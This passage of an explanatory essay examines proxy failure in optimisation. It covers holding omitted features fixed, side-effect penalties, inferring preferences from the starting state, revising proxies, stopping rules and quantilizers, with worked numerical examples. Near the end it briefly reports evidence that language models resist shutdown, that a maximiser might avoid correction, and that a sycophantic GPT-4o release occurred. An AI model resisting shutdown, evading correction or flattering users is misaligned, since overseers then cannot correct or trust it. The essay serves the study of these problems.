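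The dilemma is also less severe when there are few options, because proxy failure is a long-run result. Someone who chooses once between two flats on rent and travel time may leave out many features that matter and still choose the better flat, just as the two-room proxy could safely leave out the kitchen.

Neth argues that consequentialist decision procedures, which tell people to choose whatever has the best consequences, will often defeat their own purpose in the long run if they work by maximising some function. He applies this to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses, usually in money. He regards the metrics used in both as proxies. His argument concerns how people should decide, and it leaves open whether consequences are what make an action right.

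How much harm it does to leave features out of a cost-benefit analysis depends largely on how people use the analysis. Suppose a government compares a road with a railway, and the road comes out £10 million ahead on everything the analysts can price. Leaving out the beauty of the landscape changes the answer only if the railway's advantage in beauty is worth more than £10 million, and the government can often judge whether it is without an exact figure. The harm is much greater if the government uses the same formula for thirty years, because engineers will learn to design projects that score well on it and will give up beauty in one project after another (own example). Neth's conclusion seems right for the thirty-year policy but too strong for the single comparison.

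Neth also uses the model to explain what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which simple metrics replace people's richer values. Nguyen thinks this is bad because metrics distort those values. Neth finds that explanation incomplete, since a distorted measure can still be useful. He argues that value capture is bad because pursuing the metric eventually makes things worse according to the original values. This implies that a metric may be fine for someone who doesn't pursue it too hard.

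This accounts for a runner who chases a step count, becomes less healthy and regrets it. It fits less well if she stops caring about anything except steps. True utility is fixed, so her lost sleep and friendships still count as losses in the model. But she would no longer see them as losses, so she would have no reason of her own to look for a better measure.

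## Limiting side effects, revising the proxy and stopping

A runner who can't measure everything that matters to her health can still decide not to let her walks cut into her sleep. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a general version of this remedy, in which the optimiser may change the measured features but must leave every omitted feature at its starting value.

### Holding the omitted features fixed

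The recommendation service that starts at (2, 3, 5, 6), with a true utility of 16, then has 39 of its budget of 100 left for revenue and engagement quality. Those two features each end at about 4.42, and true utility ends at 19.83 instead of 14.14 (own calculation).

The general guarantee depends on choosing a suitable proxy. Write s_J for the measured features and s_K⁰ for the starting values of the omitted ones. The proxy is then true utility with those starting values filled in:

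û(s_J) = u(s_J, s_K⁰).

As long as the omitted features keep their starting values, the proxy equals true utility, so raising one raises the other. An anonymous reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper remarked that this is more a definition than a theorem.

Building such a proxy may still require knowledge of the omitted features. It doesn't in the recommendation example, because true utility is a plain sum and revenue plus engagement quality differs from the ideal proxy only by a constant, 11. But if true utility were xz + y, with z omitted, a unit of x would be worth z units of y. Designers who didn't know z then couldn't weigh x against y, even if z never changed (own example).

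Bad weights matter less once the omitted features are fixed. Optimising any proxy that increases in both revenue and engagement quality will use up the remaining 39. The worst division would give all of it to one of them, and true utility would then be about 17.2, still above the starting 16 (own calculation).

The restriction also preserves whatever was wrong with the starting state. For example, the service described earlier, which had put nearly all its budget into well-being, can't improve at all if diversity and well-being are fixed, although unrestricted optimisation would help it (own calculation).

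Neth's main objection is that people can't hold fixed what they can't measure. A company with no measure of community well-being can't set its ranking system to keep well-being at 6. Sometimes people can protect the resources that go into a feature instead. The runner can set a bedtime without measuring how well she sleeps, and a school can reserve Friday afternoons for work that no test covers. This only works if people keep using the protected time for its purpose, and a school under enough pressure will use Friday afternoons to teach tested material such as fractions.

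Partial protection also helps. If the service can hold diversity at 5 but can't protect well-being, well-being falls to zero, but true utility still ends at 17.25, above where it started (own calculation).

### Penalising change

Another of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers thought that holding features fixed would often be a bad idea even if it were easy. For example, if a tree is growing nearby and the proxy leaves out its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to keep its height the same. The reviewer concluded that the remedy applies only in a static world where only the robot causes change, and wasn't satisfied by the authors' reply.

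Shah and colleagues found this behaviour in a small simulation. A robot had to reach a door in a room where a toy train ran around a track. The researchers penalised the robot for any difference from the starting values of a list of features, including the train's position. The robot immediately stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays where it is.

One way to avoid this is to compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. A penalty of this kind, relative reachability, counts a change as bad if it makes other states of the world harder to reach than they would have been. In a test, the robot with this penalty walked around the train, because breaking it would have been irreversible.

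The penalty failed when the side effect was good. In another version, the train stopped unless someone gave it a new battery, and the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. Alice, the simulated person in the room, wanted the train to keep running. But using up a battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes the same criticism of both baselines, the starting state and the result of doing nothing. Neither reflects what people want, so a penalty based on either may discourage all side effects.

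The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the recommendation service maximises revenue plus engagement quality, minus λ for each unit that diversity or well-being differs from its starting value (own calculations).

| Penalty λ | Diversity and well-being at the end | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 14.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.71 and 1.71 | 17.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 and 3.16 | 18.97 |
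| 1 | 5 and 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | 19.83 |

A penalty a quarter of the right size still recovers about half of the ideal loss. A penalty of 1 does best because a unit of either feature is worth 1, so the service gives up the one unit of well-being that it can put to better use elsewhere. A penalty of 2 prevents that exchange.

However, the service needs to measure diversity and well-being to calculate the penalty, and if it could do that, the designers could have included both features in the proxy. Early work on impact penalties tried to avoid this problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably.

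### Inferring what people want from the starting state

A blanket penalty treats all changes alike. Shah and colleagues wanted a robot to work out which changes people would mind, based on the idea that people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves. Their algorithm starts with a list of a room's features and considers different weights that its occupant might place on them. For each set of weights, it simulates how someone with those preferences would probably have behaved before the robot arrived, and calculates how likely that behaviour was to leave the room as the robot finds it. It chooses the weights that make the room's current state most likely. The robot then maximises a combined score for satisfying the inferred preferences and doing its stated task.

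An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if she might otherwise have broken it. Suppose that 70 per cent of the routes she might take across a room would break the vase if she didn't care about it, and that she would always avoid it if she did. The robot initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she cares rises to 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77 per cent. If it is still intact after three, the probability is 97 per cent. If none of her routes went near the vase, the probability would stay at 50 per cent however often she crossed (own example).

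The algorithm passed five of the six tests, including the toy train and both versions of the battery task. It failed the one in which the vase stood far from Alice's route. The robot did better on that test when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase.

A harder problem is that people value many things they never worked for. The researchers give oxygen as an example. Everyone wants it in the atmosphere, but people did nothing to put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it.

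The recommendation service has the same problem. Diversity and well-being start out high, but nobody chose the original ranking to protect them. An algorithm that looked for the efforts behind the starting state might infer that the designers cared about neither (own example).

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method from small grids to simulated robots with moving joints. Checking every past that might have led to a robot's current position is impossible, so they trained models to run the simulation backwards from it. They also had the system learn its own features instead of giving it a list.

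The researchers showed the system ten snapshots of a simulated animal running backwards, and the behaviour it learned scored 7,917 on the true reward. A system trained directly on that reward scored 13,361, and a much simpler method, which just rewards the animal for resembling the average snapshot, scored 12,829. But the full method was clearly better at harder tasks such as balancing on one leg, which it learned fairly well from a single snapshot.

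These experiments mostly tested whether a robot could learn a task, not whether it would protect features that its instructions omit. For the earlier tests with vases and trains, Lindner and colleagues went back to a list of features written by hand, because they didn't expect the system to discover the relevant ones. This meant a person still had to identify the features that mattered, such as the vase. They also report that the backward models were hard to train, and that the method assumes one person shaped the world. In a real office or city, the present state is a compromise between many people and may not match what any of them prefers.

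### Revising the proxy as things change

The designers could also let the proxy change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. The robot only has to raise the proxy, so before the first review it might raise revenue by 0.01 and destroy all the diversity, lowering true utility by 4.99 (own example). A loss like this could happen under any incomplete proxy and in any interval, however short, so the best guaranteed gain is zero, achieved by switching the robot off immediately.

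Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient. A state is efficiently reachable if every feasible state that is at least as close to the starting state in every feature, and strictly closer in at least one, has a lower proxy value. An efficient service may still reduce diversity, but only when it needs the resources to raise the proxy. At (2, 3, 5, 6), it has 26 units of unused budget, which it has to use before it reduces diversity.

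Efficiency alone doesn't prevent proxy failure, because an efficient robot can also reach the state with the highest proxy value, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) (own derivation). Efficiency helps when the proxy contains the most sensitive features, those that add the most true utility per unit of resources, and weights them as true utility does. Moving resources from an omitted feature to one in the proxy then adds more true utility than it removes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, an efficient robot that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

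In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of a feature with value s is 1/(2s), so the features with the lowest values are the most sensitive. At (2, 3, 5, 6), the four sensitivities are 0.25, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.08. The designers' proxy of revenue and engagement quality is therefore the right one at the start. It is still right at (4.42, 4.42, 5, 6), where the unused budget runs out, because both features have lower values than the other two.

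What happens next depends on which feature the service cuts (own calculations):

- If it takes resources only from well-being, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state.
- If it takes them only from diversity, it reaches (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), where true utility is 19.86. Three features are now equally sensitive, so no pair is clearly the most sensitive and the guarantee runs out.

In both cases the designers then have to change the proxy or stop, because revenue and engagement quality are no longer scarcer than everything else. The robot must also move slowly enough for the designers to review in time. A ranking system that can reshape a community between two quarterly meetings doesn't meet this condition.

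### Pairing the most and least sensitive features

To guarantee the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine revising the proxy with holding features fixed. In each round, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and least sensitive features, weighted as in true utility, and all other features stay fixed. The robot then moves resources from the feature where they do the least good to the one where they do the most.

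This table shows the service over four rounds, assuming that it fully maximises each proxy before the designers choose the next. The features are listed in the order revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being (own calculations).

| Features in the proxy | State at the end of the round | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 3, 5, 6) | 16 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.74, 3, 5, 5.74) | 19.49 |
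| Engagement quality and revenue | (4.58, 4.58, 5, 5.74) | 19.91 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.20, 4.58, 5, 5.20) | 19.97 |
| Engagement quality and revenue | (4.90, 4.90, 5, 5.20) | 19.99 |

The process converges to (5, 5, 5, 5). True utility never falls between rounds and can't rise above 20, so it must level off. It can't level off while two features have different sensitivities, since moving resources between them would raise it further. If true utility is concave and the cost function is convex, any state that uses the whole budget and has equal sensitivities is optimal. These conditions roughly mean that each extra unit of a feature adds no more utility than the last and uses no less of the budget.

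The proof overlooks a case that the model allows. Suppose the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 21, all lower bounds are zero, and true utility is x + y + 0.01z. At (2, 4, 0), x is the most sensitive feature and z is the least. Because z is already at its lower bound, it cannot be reduced, and y has to stay fixed. The process is stuck at a true utility of 6, although moving resources from y to x would raise it to about 6.64. The process avoids this problem if it chooses the least sensitive feature only from those above their lower bounds (own example).

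A more serious problem is that the first round of the table puts community well-being in the proxy, the one feature the designers had no way to measure. Neth objects that the method assumes every feature is measurable in principle, since any of them might be needed. It also requires knowing how sensitive true utility is to each feature in each state, and holding the others fixed. He adds that the result relies on Compactness, which excludes utility that is bounded below. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers made much the same objection about sensitivity, arguing that computing it requires knowing both true utility and the cost function, and that anyone who knew true utility could use it as the proxy.

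The objection defeats the method as a way to reach the best state. It is less damaging to local improvement, which needs only a ranking of sensitivities and the right weights on a few features near the current state. A head of department might be sure that another hour checking results would do more good than another hour writing papers, without being able to write down a formula for good research. She would still need some measure of careful checking before she could make it a target, and she might misjudge exactly the features that people tend to forget.

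### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a more modest strategy that he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy available, start maximising it, and stop if true utility begins to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat the process. They only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse, not to measure true utility or any sensitivity.

Stopping early works very well if the recommendation service uses up its spare budget before it shrinks diversity and well-being in proportion. True utility peaks at 19.96, when the proxy reaches about 10.0, and stopping there avoids nearly all the harm (own calculation).

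Neth doesn't claim that the strategy always improves things, because true utility might fall from the start. Stopping limits the loss only if nothing drastic happens before anyone can react. The only signal to stop is a decline, so the strategy can't reveal a missed opportunity, such as the one on the straight path in the two-feature example, where true utility never falls.

Harm may also take time to show. For example, the people watching the recommendation service may notice the decline only after the proxy has risen further.

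| Further rise in the proxy before anyone notices | True utility when they stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.96 |
| 2 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 15.9 |

A short delay causes little loss, but the losses grow faster as the delay gets longer, and with a delay of 4 the service ends up worse than it started. If a decline in community well-being takes two years to become obvious, the proxy may be close to its maximum by then.

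It can also be hard to tell what caused a change. Neth points out that true utility might fall because of a natural disaster or an adversary's actions even while the proxy is doing good, in which case stopping would make things worse. It is just as possible to make the opposite mistake and continue when the proxy is doing harm. Under the payment scheme for English family doctors, the aspects of care that weren't rewarded kept improving, but more slowly, so anyone waiting for them to get worse would have seen no reason to stop.

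A comparison group would help with this. A company can leave a random sample of communities on the old ranking and compare them with the rest, so that events affecting everyone cancel out. The sample would have to consist of whole communities rather than individuals, because one person's feed affects the people around them. A comparison group doesn't solve the problem of delay, and a government that introduces a policy everywhere at once doesn't have one.

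Even when people know they should stop, they may not be able to. Neth mentions legal and institutional obstacles in public policy, and the possibility that an AI system might prevent people from switching it off. He notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play. He still thinks it is easier to make systems accept shutdown than to construct the best proxy for every state.

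The effects of optimising a proxy may be impossible to undo. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o within days of releasing the sycophantic one because it still had a copy, but there is no saved copy from which to restore a damaged community.

### A stopping rule that doesn't watch true utility

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) tests a rule that uses a known limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, and needs no observations of true utility. The difference is measured as an angle. If both rewards are weighted sums, each can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction of its fastest improvement, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the rewards disagree.

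Suppose the true arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy's arrow, and the optimiser is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow. If φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, the movement must also raise true reward. Once the sum reaches 90 degrees, that is no longer certain, so the optimiser stops. Early in optimisation, the optimiser can usually move almost straight along the proxy's arrow, but constraints later force it to turn away, which increases φ.

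We can apply a simplified version of this to the recommendation service. The proxy weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the true weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), so the arrows are 45 degrees apart. Suppose the service follows the same path as before, moving in a straight line while it has spare budget. The result depends on how much the designers know about the angle (own calculations).

| Largest angle the designers think possible | When the service stops | True utility |
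|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | Shortly before true utility peaks | 19.96 |
| 60 degrees | When the spare budget runs out | 19.83 |
| 80 degrees | Immediately | 16 |

With a limit of 80 degrees, the service gains nothing, although the first part of the path was safe. The rule was similarly cautious in the experiments, where it always prevented true reward from declining but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The researchers describe the loss as somewhat surprising.

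The rule avoids Neth's problems of delay and attribution because nobody has to notice anything going wrong. But for a subset proxy, the angle depends on how much the omitted features matter. If well-being counted three times as much as each of the other features, the angle would be 66 degrees instead of 45 (own calculation). Designers who haven't thought of a feature, or have no idea how important it is, can't justify a limit below 90 degrees.

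### Aiming lower

Designers can build a system that doesn't maximise the proxy, instead of deciding when to stop one that does. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses an action at random from the top q proportion of actions, ranked by the proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest that such a system might be easier to correct when someone discovers a mistake in its values, whereas a maximiser might try to avoid correction.

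Quantilizers protect best against rare disasters. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and the one with the highest proxy score is a catastrophe. A maximiser always picks it, whereas a quantilizer with q = 10 per cent chooses at random from the top 100 and picks it once in a hundred times. In general, a quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as a random choice from all the actions would, so expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large (own derivation). This limit is useful only if the random choice is fairly safe. It may be when the actions are everyday things that people do, but it may not be when they include everything a powerful machine could do.

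Subset proxies are a less favourable case for a quantilizer, because the harm from omitting features is often spread across all the high-scoring actions. In the two-feature example, suppose each action divides the whole budget of 20 between happiness and beauty, with at least 1 going to each, and every division is equally likely. The quantilizer ranks these divisions by happiness (own calculations).

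| Rule for choosing a division | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| Any division, at random | 6.08 |
| Top 50 per cent for happiness | 6.08 |
| Top 25 per cent | 5.62 |
| Top 10 per cent | 5.05 |
| The single highest | 4.25 |

The quantilizer does better than the maximiser but never better than chance. Every division in the top 10 per cent neglects beauty, so choosing one of them at random still neglects it. The proxy would look more useful if many of the actions wasted part of the budget, because ranking by happiness would then help to exclude them.

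An aspiration-based design gives the system a level of the proxy to reach and no reason to exceed it. Suppose the recommendation service must bring revenue plus engagement quality to exactly a given level. The table shows the highest and lowest true utility possible when it does so (own calculations).

| Target for the proxy | Highest possible true utility | Lowest possible true utility |
|---|---|---|
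| 8 | 19.66 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 19.48 | 12 |
| 14 | 16 | 14 |
| 14.14 (the maximum) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

With a target of 14, even the most considerate service could only just match its starting utility of 16. Lower targets leave room for diversity and well-being but don't protect them. Minimum thresholds for revenue and engagement quality don't protect them either.

How the system reaches its target therefore matters as much as the target. From (2, 3, 5, 6), the service can reach any target up to 8.83 without changing diversity or well-being. An efficient service would do so, since it never cuts a feature unnecessarily. With a target of 8, it would end with a true utility of 19 (own calculation). Above 8.83, it has to take resources from the omitted features, and the harm depends on how far past 8.83 it goes.

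Aiming lower doesn't help when the easiest way to reach the target is also the harmful one. Suppose the school that can choose between good teaching (2 points an hour) and drilling (3 points an hour) has to raise its test scores by 20 points. Ten hours of teaching would achieve this and raise curiosity by 20 as well. But staff who care only about the target and want to finish sooner can get the same score by drilling for six hours and forty minutes, which lowers curiosity by nearly 7 (own example).

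Setting a modest target doesn't help much if the harm comes early, as it did in the training on medical checklists, where even a modest target might have been too high. Targets also tend to rise, as they did in Texas. A school that could once have met its target by using spare time might later have had to take time from something else.
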